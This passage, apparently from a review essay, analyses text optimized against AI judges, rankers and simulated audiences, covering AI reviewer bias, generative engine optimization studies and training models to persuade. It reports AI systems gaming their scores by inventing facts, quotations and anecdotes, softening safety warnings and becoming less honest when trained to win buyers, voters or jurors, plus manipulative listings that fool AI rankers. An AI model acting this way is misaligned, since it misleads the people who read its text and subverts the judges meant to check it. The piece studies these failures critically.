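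Selection appears to matter more. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first finds marking criteria that predict how often a paper will be cited. It then proposes revisions to a paper, scores them on those criteria, and continues from the best-scoring version for up to 120 iterations. For papers near the borderline of acceptance, the average score rose by 3.33 points. The gain was 1.24 points when the system had only a general goal of improving the paper's impact instead of the criteria, and 1.46 when it had the criteria but not the iterative search.

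Of these studies of human drafts, only this one directly measures how much selection contributes. But it used the same criteria to guide the search and to score the final text, so some of the 3.33 points may reflect text that fits the criteria without being better.

### What AI judges reward

If selection matters, the judge's preferences matter too. To test these preferences, Li and colleagues rewrote each paper twelve ways, changing one feature of its presentation at a time in opposite directions, and had five AI reviewers score the results. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score for the three features with the largest effects.

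| Feature | More assertive version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| How widely the findings apply | +0.14 | −0.29 |

The team instructed the models to keep the findings and the limits of the evidence the same when rewriting. Its automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations, so some claims may have changed anyway. Even so, these reviewers penalised caution more than they rewarded boldness, at least for novelty and scope.

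In the selection model, this means the score correlates negatively with keeping a hedge. The models already tend to drop hedges, such as "may help" in the insole ad, and a judge like these would add to that tendency.

One stricter prompt lowered the reviewers' scores by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers remained about as sensitive to the wording. The prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and ruled out rewarding presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

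As a counterexample, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that rewriting 60 papers once with AI raised their scores from AI reviewers and added both hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and words of emphasis, such as "robust". The extra hedges may have appeared because the rewrites responded to AI-written reviews, and reviewers often complain that a paper claims too much. A count of hedging words doesn't show whether the original hedges stayed on the claims that needed them. The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between pairs rising from 0.497 to 0.529.

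### Judges that favour machine prose

An AI judge may also score text higher because a model wrote it. Self-preference is the narrower tendency of a model to favour its own output. In Alexander's study, models scored their own final work about 9 points higher, on average, than the other graders did, but the gap varied widely. Haiku 4.5 scored itself 37 points higher, while Opus 5.5 scored itself 7 points lower and GPT-6 Sol 3 points lower. The models that gave themselves high scores also tended to give high scores to everyone else.

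Self-preference is difficult to measure because a good model's output may deserve the high score the model gives it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many earlier figures mix bias with real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted outside score from the score a model gives its own answer, and counting only the excess as bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) also compares a judge's scores with an independent judge's, and adjusts for how harsh each judge is. It still finds that some models favour their own output and that of related models.

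In two studies, AI judges favored model-written text over human-written text, which matters for a loop that begins with a human draft. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an AI judge compared a section of a published academic paper with a model's version of that section and picked the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases, depending on the writer and the setup. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave model-written papers an average score of 6.21, compared with 5.94 for papers written by people. The model-written text might sometimes have been better, but the first study used expert writing as its standard of quality.

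This bias would do the most harm in round 1. The seed draft is usually the only human-written candidate, so it may lose to the first competent rewrite whether or not the change improves it. After that, every candidate comes from a model, and the bias can affect the judge's choice only if some sound more machine-like than others. With such a judge, letting the current version compete against its rewrites does little to protect the author's wording.

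The judge's bias can be changed. *Aligning Autoresearch* adjusted the judge's marking criteria using sections by human experts, and on new papers the judge then scored the human versions higher. This corrects how the judge scores academic prose, but the judge still doesn't compare a rewrite with its seed draft.

### Rewarding politeness, with and without limits

A classifier gives a narrower signal than a judge with a marking guide, so the drawbacks of optimizing for it are easier to see. Ziegenbein and colleagues tested their editing model on 225 arguments from online discussions that human annotators had considered inappropriate. Annotators could give an argument that label for being emotionally manipulative, not serious or open to other views, or too confused to follow.

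The model proposed separate edits to individual sentences. An edit counted as human-like if it passed three automatic tests: it had to keep the sentence's meaning similar enough, not worsen its grammar, and add and delete words in a pattern that resembled human editing. Half of the training reward measured appropriateness, and the system applied only the edits that passed all three tests before calculating that half. Edits that failed therefore added nothing to that half of the reward, even if they made the argument more polite.

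The team also trained versions with some or all of the tests removed. The table shows the share of edited arguments that the classifier accepted and the BERTScore between the original and edited arguments.

| What the training rewarded | Accepted as appropriate | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 0.71 |
| Appropriateness only | 90% | 0.33 |
| Appropriateness and sentence similarity | 77% | 0.38 |
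| Appropriateness and grammar | 79% | 0.47 |
| Appropriateness, grammar and editing pattern | 67% | 0.55 |
| Appropriateness and all three tests | 42% | 0.74 |

The first two rows give an unusually direct estimate of the drift caused by optimizing for a score, because both versions used the same model and editing instruction and made a single pass. Training on appropriateness alone more than doubled the share of accepted arguments, but BERTScore fell from 0.71 to 0.33. If an untouched argument scores 1, more than half of the total fall came from the training and the rest from the instruction to edit, though BERTScore is too crude for this division to be precise. The 90 percent acceptance rate also looks better than it should, because the same classifier apparently provided both the training reward and the final verdict.

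Rewarding similarity sentence by sentence did little to protect the argument as a whole. In the third row, 95 percent of edits passed the similarity test, yet BERTScore was only 0.38. Each edit could change its sentence by a permitted amount, and these changes could add up over many edits. Combining all three tests did protect the text, but the fully trained model then made arguments acceptable only slightly more often than the untrained one.

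An earlier system by the same group, built on the older model Alpaca, rewarded the similarity of the whole argument to the original. It showed a similar trade-off between appropriateness and similarity. When appropriateness was the only goal, the classifier accepted 72 percent of arguments and BERTScore was 0.19. When similarity was weighted more heavily than appropriateness, BERTScore rose to 0.83, but acceptance fell to 29 percent, lower than for Alpaca without the training.

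A more capable editor can make more arguments acceptable while staying closer to the originals. Given the same instruction and no special training, GPT-5 made 62 percent of the arguments acceptable, with a BERTScore of 0.63.

### What eleven rounds did to the limits

Ziegenbein and colleagues ran the fully trained model for 11 rounds. Over those rounds, the share of accepted arguments rose by 0.240 and BERTScore fell by 0.243, but the share of edits that passed the similarity test fell by only 0.068.

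By round 11, repetition had undone the protection that the similarity test provided. The model had reached 66 percent acceptance and a BERTScore of 0.50, close to the 67 percent and 0.55 that a model trained without the test reached in a single pass.

The loop also became less efficient. All 225 arguments started out as inappropriate, so acceptance rose from zero to 42% in the first round, while BERTScore fell by 0.26. That is a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each 0.01 of BERTScore lost. The gain per 0.01 dropped to about 1.2 points from round 1 to round 5, and to only 0.7 from round 5 to round 11. An operator who watched only the acceptance rate would have seen slow progress, but not that each point gained was lowering BERTScore by more than twice as much as in the first round.

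The edits also got worse. In round 1, 67 percent passed all three tests, but in round 11 only 38 percent did, mostly because of grammar. Meanwhile, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, fell from 38.5 to 26.6. The arguments were becoming more predictable, which fits the team's conclusion that repeated editing pushes them toward generic politeness and away from the writer's intent.

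The study can't show how much of the later drift came from the reward, because nobody ran the untrained model for 11 rounds. It might have drifted just as far.

### When readers prefer the version that drifted

Readers strongly preferred the round 11 version, ranking it first 82 percent of the time, but this result comes from three people comparing versions of 100 arguments. They ranked the fully trained model's first-round version first 9 percent of the time, the untrained model's 8 percent, and a version from the earlier Alpaca system, with equal weight on appropriateness and similarity, 1 percent.

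Raters ranked the Alpaca version last 72 percent of the time, though it was about as far from the original as the winner, with an average BERTScore of 0.44 compared with 0.50. These two versions had moved furthest from the writer's draft but finished at opposite ends of the ranking, so closeness to the original doesn't explain the raters' preferences. A loop that relied on those preferences to detect lost intent would not have flagged round 11.

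The preference for round 11 may still have been sensible, since the loop was meant to change rude or confusing arguments. But the raters could not know whether a writer wanted to persuade an opponent or to sound angry.

Expert readers show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues asked people with advanced training in machine learning to compare unlabeled pairs of original papers and their system's revisions. Three readers judged each pair, and a majority preferred the revision in 79 percent of the 364 pairs. The system could not edit the tables of results and was instructed not to change the science, but Zhao and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it introduced no subtle errors, for example in descriptions of methods. A reader who finds the revised description clearer has no particular reason to check it against the experiment.

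Readers can help detect lost intent if they are asked about the writer's views instead of how much they like the text. An operator could show one group the seed draft and another the rewrite, then ask both what the writer believes, how strongly, and on what grounds. Röttger and colleagues used ratings of this kind to find distortions in political writing. If readers of the rewrite describe a calmer or more certain person than readers of the seed draft do, the rewrite has drifted, even if they like it.

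## Rewriting to rank higher with an AI recommender

An AI shopping assistant has only a few places at the top of its list, whereas an AI judge with a marking guide can give every text a high score. Sellers therefore have to beat each other's pages to reach the top. The signal each seller optimizes for is the page's rank, which rivals can change by rewriting their own pages.

### Why sellers and publishers rewrite for AI

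When someone asks an AI system which boots to buy, it may search the web, retrieve some pages, rank them, and write an answer that recommends or cites a few. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of editing pages so that these systems recommend or cite them more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) that personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can now compare options and carry out tasks for their users. A shopper who relies on one may never see the pages it rejected.

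Some advice to sellers is mild. Campbell (2026) reports in *AI Shopping* that two speakers from the search marketing company seoClarity recommended making pages readable, using the words shoppers use, and keeping product data consistent.

The evidence that generative engine optimization (GEO) works is weaker than its popularity suggests. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and traced the field's best-known figure, a gain of "up to 40%", to an experiment that gave GPT-3.5 five web pages and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, measured with more weight on words near the beginning, from 19.3 to 27.2 percent. Because the model was given the page, the experiment couldn't show whether a search would have found it. The experiment also didn't strictly require added statistics and references to be true.

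Later tests were less encouraging. *C-SEO Bench*, a 2025 benchmark covered in the survey, tested rewriting methods in six subject areas, and only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and area clearly helped. The gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same methods. In another test that included the search step, rewriting the body of a page made the AI about 6 percent less likely to cite it, because the page became harder to retrieve.

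### How CHASE simulates competing pages

Most GEO experiments rewrite a page once. Gao and colleagues built the ranking simulation *CHASE* to see what happens when many competing pages adapt to the same AI ranker for 20 rounds. Each round has four stages:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite orders the documents that compete for a query. It does this five times, with the documents shuffled, and the simulation averages their positions.
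2. **Discriminate.** A program measures 25 features of every document, such as its length, its density of quotations and its similarity to the query. A statistical model picks the five features that best separate the top 10 percent from the rest. The top documents' averages on those features become the targets.
3. **Rewrite.** GPT-5.4-mini edits some of the other documents toward the targets. A document outside the top 10 percent has, on average, a 2 in 7 chance of being chosen. The simulation rejects a rewrite if it changes the length by more than half.
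4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The simulation covers three kinds of recommendation (retail products, video games and books) and three kinds of question answering (web, news and debate). Each domain has 20 queries with 5 to 10 documents per query, taken from *C-SEO Bench*. The team ran the simulation five times with different random seeds. Using models from three companies reduces the risk that the ranker or the judge favours its own prose.

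Rank was a reasonable proxy for visibility. When the ranking model wrote an answer from the documents, a cited document had ranked above an uncited one about 85 percent of the time.

Unlike the insole loop, *CHASE* replaces the previous version with the rewrite even if the rewrite ranks lower, so the ranking shapes the text only by setting targets. Those targets may be wrong. If the top-ranked pages happen to be long, lower-ranked pages will grow longer whether or not length helped the top pages rank well. This is the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

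### What the falling correlation means

The main result is a drop in the rank correlation between how close a document is to the current targets and how highly the quality judge scores it.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
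| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The average fall across the six domains was 0.068. Average quality barely changed in most of them and rose in Retail.

A falling correlation is a weaker finding than falling quality, because it can happen without any page getting worse. Suppose five websites explain how to renew a library card, and the two best explanations also have clear headings. Headings then help to predict quality. If the other three sites add headings, headings no longer predict quality, but all five pages are at least as useful as before. Correlation and quality also moved separately in *CHASE*, where Books had the largest drop in quality but the smallest drop in correlation, and the correlation in Retail nearly halved as quality rose.

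The measure also compares quality with resemblance to the winners on five features, rather than with rank itself, and the simulation selects those features anew each round. The ranker could still be putting the best documents first for reasons the 25 features don't capture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that missing features may explain part of the decline.

The correlations were small at the start and fluctuated. In News, the correlation was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, and dropped to 0.060 only in the last five rounds. In a variant of the Debate simulation with a slightly different rule for choosing which documents to rewrite, the correlation was 0.050 instead of 0.104 before any rewriting. That gap is nearly as large as the whole decline in the main Debate runs. But the correlation still fell in the variant, and six declines out of six would be unlikely if each domain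 were equally likely to go up or down.

Contrary to expectation, 20 rounds of copying the winners barely changed the average embedding similarity between documents competing for the same query. It changed by no more than 0.014 in any domain, and in Retail it fell slightly. Embeddings respond strongly to topic, though, so the pages could have grown more alike in layout or tone without much effect on this number.

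### Random targets

To test whether repeated rewriting alone caused the decline, Gao and colleagues replaced the winners' features with randomly chosen targets in three domains.

| Domain | Change in correlation, ranking targets | Change in correlation, random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Retail gives the clearest comparison because the correlation started at about 0.1 in both the main simulation and the random-target control. In Debate, the control started at 0.009, so there was little correlation to lose. In News, the correlation fell about a third as much in the control as in the main simulation, which suggests that rewriting toward any target caused some of the decline. The control used three seeds per domain and the main simulation used five, so the control's small changes are less certain.

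The results from the three domains suggest that copying the winners weakens the link between looking like a winner and being good. They don't show whether copying also moves documents further from their seed drafts, because the control measured only this link and how similar the documents were to each other.

### An audit against the previous version

Gao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare 3,472 accepted rewrites with the versions they came from, checking for invented facts and lost citations or quotations. It passed 93.0 percent of the rewrites and found invented facts in 3.4 percent, a missing citation in 2.3 percent and a missing quotation in 2.1 percent.

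Some fabrication is unsurprising, because the rewriting instructions conflict. They forbid inventing facts, statistics or quotes, but they also tell the model to add quotations attributed to experts when the winners have more quotations, and to add recent years "to signal freshness" when the winners mention more dates. If a page has no expert quotation to reuse, the model can't add one without making it up. Similarly, GPT-4 made up a friend called Lisa when its judge called for personal anecdotes.

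A fabrication rate of 3.4 percent per rewrite can leave a much larger share of documents affected. A document that never reached the top 10 percent would go through about 20 × 2/7, or 5.7, rewrites. If each one has an independent 3.4 percent chance of adding a fabrication, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.034)^{5.7}\approx 18\%$$

By the same reasoning, about a third of such documents would fail at least one of the three checks at some point.

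These estimates assume that every document is equally risky, the auditor is always right, and every rewrite is accepted. If all the fabrications occurred in the most vulnerable tenth of documents, only about 9 percent of documents would ever contain one. If the risk were equal but the auditor missed half of the fabrications, about 33 percent would. Documents that spent some rounds in the top 10 percent would go through fewer rewrites.

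The 18 percent figure isn't the share of final documents that contain a fabrication, because a later rewrite might remove one. But the simulation makes removal less likely by instructing the rewriter to preserve every factual claim in the version it receives, which includes any false claim from an earlier round. The auditor compares the rewrite with that same version, so it passes a false claim that appears in both. An invented award added in round 3 would therefore count as one error in that round and as faithful editing afterward.

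The pass rate rose from 90.3 percent in the earliest audited round to 96.4 percent after 15 rounds. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that accumulating damage is unlikely to explain the falling correlation. But documents can still drift from their seed drafts while the pass rate holds steady or improves, because even at 96 percent, every further round adds some new errors to the existing ones.

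The audit also defined damage narrowly. A rewrite could drop "may help", move a safety warning to the bottom of the page, or turn a plain description into a sales pitch and still pass all three checks. Some changes in tone were deliberate, because one of the possible targets was how enthusiastic the text sounded.

Other researchers have built measures that would fill part of this gap. *RLRF* (2025), a study of multi-round ranking competitions, defines a faithfulness score that compares the current document with the initial one. The score is based on the current document's sentences, so it should catch additions better than omissions. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) compares each edit with the version before it, as the *CHASE* audit does. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) compares the optimized page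 with the original, but only through word overlap and embeddings, which can miss a reversed claim.

Wen and colleagues propose reporting three results for every GEO method: how much visibility the page gained, how well the AI system still carried out the user's request, and how often the edits stayed within agreed limits. If the task allows only reordering, a rewrite that also deletes a caveat would count as a violation no matter how far the page rose. Wen and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal.

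### Rewriting product listings in E-GEO

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, tested something closer to the insole shop's problem. They adapted 13,746 shopping requests from posts on a Reddit forum about durable goods, matched each with ten Amazon listings, and set aside 2,000 requests for testing. For each test request, an AI ranker ordered the ten listings, a rewriter edited one of them without seeing the request, and the ranker ordered them again. The study measured how many places the edited listing moved. Its latest version, from November 2026, uses five rankers: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's V3.2.

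The team first had GPT-4.1 rewrite the listings using 15 prompts based on common marketing ideas, such as sounding authoritative, adding answers to common questions or telling a story. These rewrites moved the average listing down the ranking in 60 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranker.

They then had GPT-4.1 improve the prompts. In each step, a model used the current prompt to rewrite 100 listings, and four rankers scored the results. GPT-4.1 read the scores, explained what seemed to work, and wrote a new prompt. After two passes through 1,000 training listings, they kept the prompt that did best on a separate set of 500. Although the prompt went through many revisions, each test listing was rewritten only once. GPT-4.1 never received scores from GPT-5 or Claude, so results with those two rankers show whether the prompts work beyond the four rankers used in training.

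The table gives the average number of places gained or lost across the five rankers.

| Prompt | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a story | −4.36 | −0.25 |
| Write an advertisement | −1.82 | +0.20 |
| Cut to one plain sentence | −1.49 | −0.42 |
| Sound authoritative | −0.64 | +0.12 |
| Use rare words | −0.27 | +0.29 |
| Make it fluent | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Stress advantages over rivals | +0.03 | +0.26 |
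| Average of all 15 | −0.75 | +0.02 |

Optimization improved 63 of the 75 combinations, but mostly by undoing the damage the first prompts had caused. Compared with leaving the listing alone, the average optimized prompt gained almost nothing, and the best combination gained 0.67 places. A seller who compared only the old and new prompts would see a large improvement and might not notice that the original listing ranked about as well.

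The storytelling prompt included an instruction to leave out specific product details, and listings rewritten with it fell more than four places. The one-sentence prompt also removed information and lowered rank. With rankers like these, a loop that kept the highest-ranked version would discard rewrites that had lost most of their facts. In the selection model, *r* would be positive for that kind of drift.

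### The style that the prompts converged on

The 15 prompts were very different at first, but optimization made them alike. Bagga and colleagues scored them for ten features and found that most of the optimized prompts specified a similar listing, with an opening summary, labelled sections, bullet points, typical uses, answers to buyers' likely questions, and many of the words people might search for.

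One published example is a rewritten listing for shoe insoles. The original advertised shock absorption and a top cloth that "helps keep feet cool and dry". The rewrite kept the word "helps" but called the fabric moisture-wicking and added that the insoles reduce impact on the knees and lower back. It also put likely search terms next to the product's features, along with the questions each feature was supposed to answer. Those additions are more for a search system than for someone buying insoles.

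In another example, the original listing for a phone case warned against submerging it in water. The rewrite moved "Waterproof" nearer the front of the headline and softened the warning to "not designed for full submersion". Another listing, for a speaker, gave the Bluetooth version as 3.0 in the title and 4.0 in the description. The rewrite kept only 4.0, which made the page clearer, but the model had no way to determine which number was right.

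### How E-GEO handled accuracy

The optimizer's score depended only on rank, but its instructions also told it to maintain accuracy while making the listings more appealing. Nearly all of the initial prompts told the rewriter to keep the core information, and the optimized prompts kept this instruction. This is only weak evidence that the rankers rewarded accuracy, because the optimizer had been told to maintain it.

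Some optimized prompts also made accuracy harder. The one that began as "make it fluent" includes instructions to be factually accurate and to add a sign of trustworthiness, such as a satisfaction guarantee, an expert recommendation or positive reviews. A small shop may have none of these. GEO researchers often rely on instructions to keep rewrites accurate. For instance, the prompts in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) forbid fabricated sources and unverifiable numbers, but the paper leaves optimization with a faithfulness constraint to future work.

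Bagga and colleagues had three volunteers rate 100 pairs of originals and rewrites for faithfulness from 0 to 100. The average was 91.1, and no rating was below 77. In the lowest-rated pairs, the rewrites had added ordinary marketing claims, such as that a pair of flip-flops was comfortable and stylish or that a raincoat's zipper was easy to use.

This is good evidence against wholesale invention, but it covers only one prompt, the optimized version of "sound authoritative", which tells the model not to add or infer any details. Several of the other prompts have no such rule. The team also compared seven rewriting models with a one-sentence prompt that asked for a higher rank and didn't mention accuracy. Results ranged from a loss of 0.49 places to a gain of 1.12, but the volunteers didn't rate any of those rewrites. An average score also doesn't show what kind of error occurred. A listing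 with one false safety claim among many true statements could still score above 90.

### Flagging questionable listings

A ranker might place a rewritten listing higher because the rewrite is more useful or because it manipulates the ranker. To find out which, Bagga and colleagues told the rankers to flag any product with a questionable description and to move clearly misleading, manipulative or unrealistic listings toward the bottom. They then tested 14 deliberately manipulative rewriting methods on 200 listings.

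The instruction worked well against obvious exaggeration. All five rankers flagged every listing full of superlatives, and those listings fell by 2.3 to 4.2 places. It worked less well against false claims that sounded specific. Listings with invented statistics lost rank with three of the rankers but gained about 1.7 places with the other two, even though those two flagged around 60 percent of them. That gain is more than twice the best result for any optimized prompt in the main experiment.

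The team also gave the prompt optimizer the harder task of raising rank while avoiding flags. Compared with the starting prompts, the optimized prompts lowered the flag rate by 60 percentage points and raised listings by 2.2 places, averaged over four starting prompts and five rankers. Prompts that began with exaggeration or emotional pressure ended up asking for neutral, factual descriptions. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this simple defence, higher rank reflects real improvements in content.

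The result for tone is fairly convincing. Rankers instructed to penalise hype pushed the text toward dry, neutral prose, whereas in the invented insole ad, urgency earned more clicks. The shift toward neutral prose can also be drift, since a shop owner with a warm, chatty style would lose it. The direction depends on the ranker's instructions, so a shopping assistant that isn't told to penalise hype might favour a different tone.

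The evidence on honesty is weaker. The rankers judged each rewritten listing without seeing the original, so they could judge only whether a claim looked suspicious. "Moisture-wicking" looks ordinary whether or not it is true. The optimizer also had instructions to maintain accuracy, so the test doesn't show how well plausible lies would do if it were free to use them. A more direct test would remove every unsupported addition from the rewritten listings and rank them again. If the listings kept their gains, the likely cause would be better organisation, and if they lost them, the cause would be the additions.

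### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

*CHASE* appears to show that when content is optimized for rank, its success no longer reflects its quality, while *E-GEO* appears to show that this optimization improves content. The papers measured different things, so both results could be right.

| | *CHASE* | *E-GEO* |
|---|---|---|
| Who rewrites | Many competing documents | One listing, while nine rivals stay the same |
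| Rewrites per document | About 5.7 over 20 rounds, if it never reaches the top | One, using a prompt revised many times |
| Main result | How well resemblance to the winners predicts judged quality | Places gained with an AI ranker |
| Evidence about quality | Scores from a separate AI judge | Inferred from which rewrites the rankers flagged |
| Check on accuracy | AI audit against the previous version | 100 pairs rated by people against the original |

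*E-GEO* has no separate measure of whether a listing became more useful to shoppers, so "improvement" there means the listing rose in the ranking without looking manipulative. *CHASE* measures quality separately, and its Retail results fit *E-GEO*'s conclusion. The judge's average quality score rose from 3.51 to 3.62, with nearly all of the gain in the first ten rounds. Over those rounds, the correlation between quality and resemblance to the winners fell from 0.110 to 0.032, so a winning style became a poorer sign of quality even as the listings got somewhat better.

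A seller whose advantage shrinks as rivals catch up, as in *C-SEO Bench*, has a reason to rewrite again, even if the page was already clear and accurate. Each extra rewrite is another chance to add something false. Bagga and colleagues studied one seller at a time and say they don't know what would happen if many sellers optimized against one another.

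## Training on simulated buyers, voters and readers

A language model can play a shopper by reading a short description of a person and answering as that person might. A seller can then test a pitch on simulated customers within minutes and use their choices to train the model that writes the pitches.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users, and found that the models' messages usually became less honest as well. The models wrote each message from a source text in one pass, rather than editing a person's draft over many rounds, and all the optimization happened beforehand, in training. The results show how training a model to win over an audience can change the way it writes, which is only one part of an editing loop.

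### How the training worked

The model had to write a one-paragraph sales pitch from a product listing, a short campaign speech from a political candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. All three prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write competing messages from the same source. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 personas, then chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The personas were brief first-person biographies, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

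One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to produce messages like those the personas had chosen. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the personas thought of the competing messages. Afterwards the personas chose between messages from the trained and untrained models. A gain of 6 percent means they chose the trained model's message about 56 percent of the time. They had to pick one of the two products, so a "6 percent increase in sales" doesn't mean more people bought something.

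To measure honesty, a second model, GPT-4o, answered a yes-or-no question, called a probe, about each message. For sales, the question was whether the message showed conduct that US consumer law would treat as unfair or deceptive. For elections and social media, the question in the disinformation probe was whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source.

In one sales example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch promised "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it said the case was silicone, which the listing had not stated.

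### Large percentages of small numbers

The paper's abstract reports a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing and a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media. Both are relative increases from low starting rates. The table gives the percentage of messages that each probe flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Probe | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
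| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation, sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.22 |
| Disinformation, elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation, social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The 14 percent rise is from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of Llama's pitches, or about three more flagged pitches in every 1,024. The 188.6 percent rise is from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's social media posts, or about 32 more in every 1,024. Llama's social media disinformation fell by 29 percent with text feedback, but its posts still contained unsupported figures more often than Qwen's did.

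Two of the abstract's comparisons combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3 percent gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9 percent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but that Qwen model gained only 2.4 percent in votes. The social media figures all come from one model.

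### Which results are firm

The rise in deceptive marketing for Llama could easily be chance. The untrained model had 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches in its three runs, and the trained model had 28, 26 and 26. Most of the increase comes from the untrained model's unusually low count of 18 in one run. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time.

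Qwen's rise in flagged social media posts is much clearer. The untrained model had 16 to 18 per run, and the model trained with text feedback had 48 to 50. But the size of the increase is less certain than it looks from those narrow ranges. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained model had not seen either audience, so its rate of flagged posts should have been about the same both times, but it was 1.66 percent in the first set of experiments and 2.70 percent in the second. The trained model reached 4.79 percent in both, so the increase was 189 percent in the first set and 77 percent in the second.

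With this second audience, misrepresentation rose by 18 percent on average. For Llama trained with text feedback, the rate rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and each of its three runs after training had a higher rate than any of the three before. Disinformation in election speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The most consistent change was in populist language, which became more common in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, by 6 to 25 percent. For Qwen with the first audience, it rose from about 27 to 30 percent of speeches.

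People checked only 20 examples for each probe. The misrepresentation probe caught eight of ten deceptive pitches and wrongly flagged none of ten honest ones. Ten is too few when the measured rates are this low. A probe that wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest pitches could account for most of Llama's flags, yet it would flag none of ten honest pitches about 82 percent of the time.

The disinformation probe is also narrow. It would miss an invented quotation, and a post without numbers can't fail it. In a published example about a bombing, the untrained model gave no casualty figures, one trained model correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and the other reported 80. If training simply makes posts more specific, the number of wrong figures could rise even if each figure is no more likely to be wrong than before.

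A bigger gap is the lack of a control trained on randomly chosen messages, so further training alone may explain some of the change. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), models trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful, but so did models trained on a similar amount of Reddit text. The comparison is loose because those models learned from posts by people and other agents, whereas Qwen and Llama learned from their own messages. But one of the sales results also suggests that further training alone had some effect. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most, by 57 percent, with rejection fine-tuning, even though that method improved its sales by only 0.08 percent.

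The instruction to stay faithful to the source was present both before and after training. Unsupported claims still increased, so the instruction doesn't fully prevent them. We can't tell from this result how much worse the messages would have been without it.

### What people chose

El and Zou also tested the sales model on people. They recruited 40 and dropped two who failed attention checks. The remaining 38 each compared pitches from the trained and untrained models for about 25 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2 percent). The simulated audience had favored the trained model by almost exactly the same margin.

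The reported significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, though about 19 people judged each pair of pitches. If one pitch in a pair is clearly better, most of them will choose it. The result would still be significant at the 5 percent level if people's choices on the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, but not if the correlation were 0.2.

Nobody checked whether people preferred the pitches that contained false claims. At a rate of 2.6 percent, the probe would flag only one or two of the 49 trained pitches, so the kind of deception it detects can't explain a preference spread over hundreds of choices.

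In the simulated sales, Llama's training added about 0.3 flagged pitches per hundred. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 points of a gain of nearly 6. Something else made the pitches more attractive, perhaps clearer writing or vague praise such as "high-quality materials" that the probe did not flag. For Qwen's posts, the extra disinformation could account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained.

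### A courtroom version

No one seems to have published a direct replication. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test. It had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a larger Qwen model as the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented claims easier to identify than in an advertisement. The prosecutor's reward was how much three rounds of argument raised the juror's estimate of the chance of conviction.

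Against a juror who began at 10 percent, the models fabricated about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The effect was far larger than in the sales experiment, and it carried over to selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice, which the models had not trained on.

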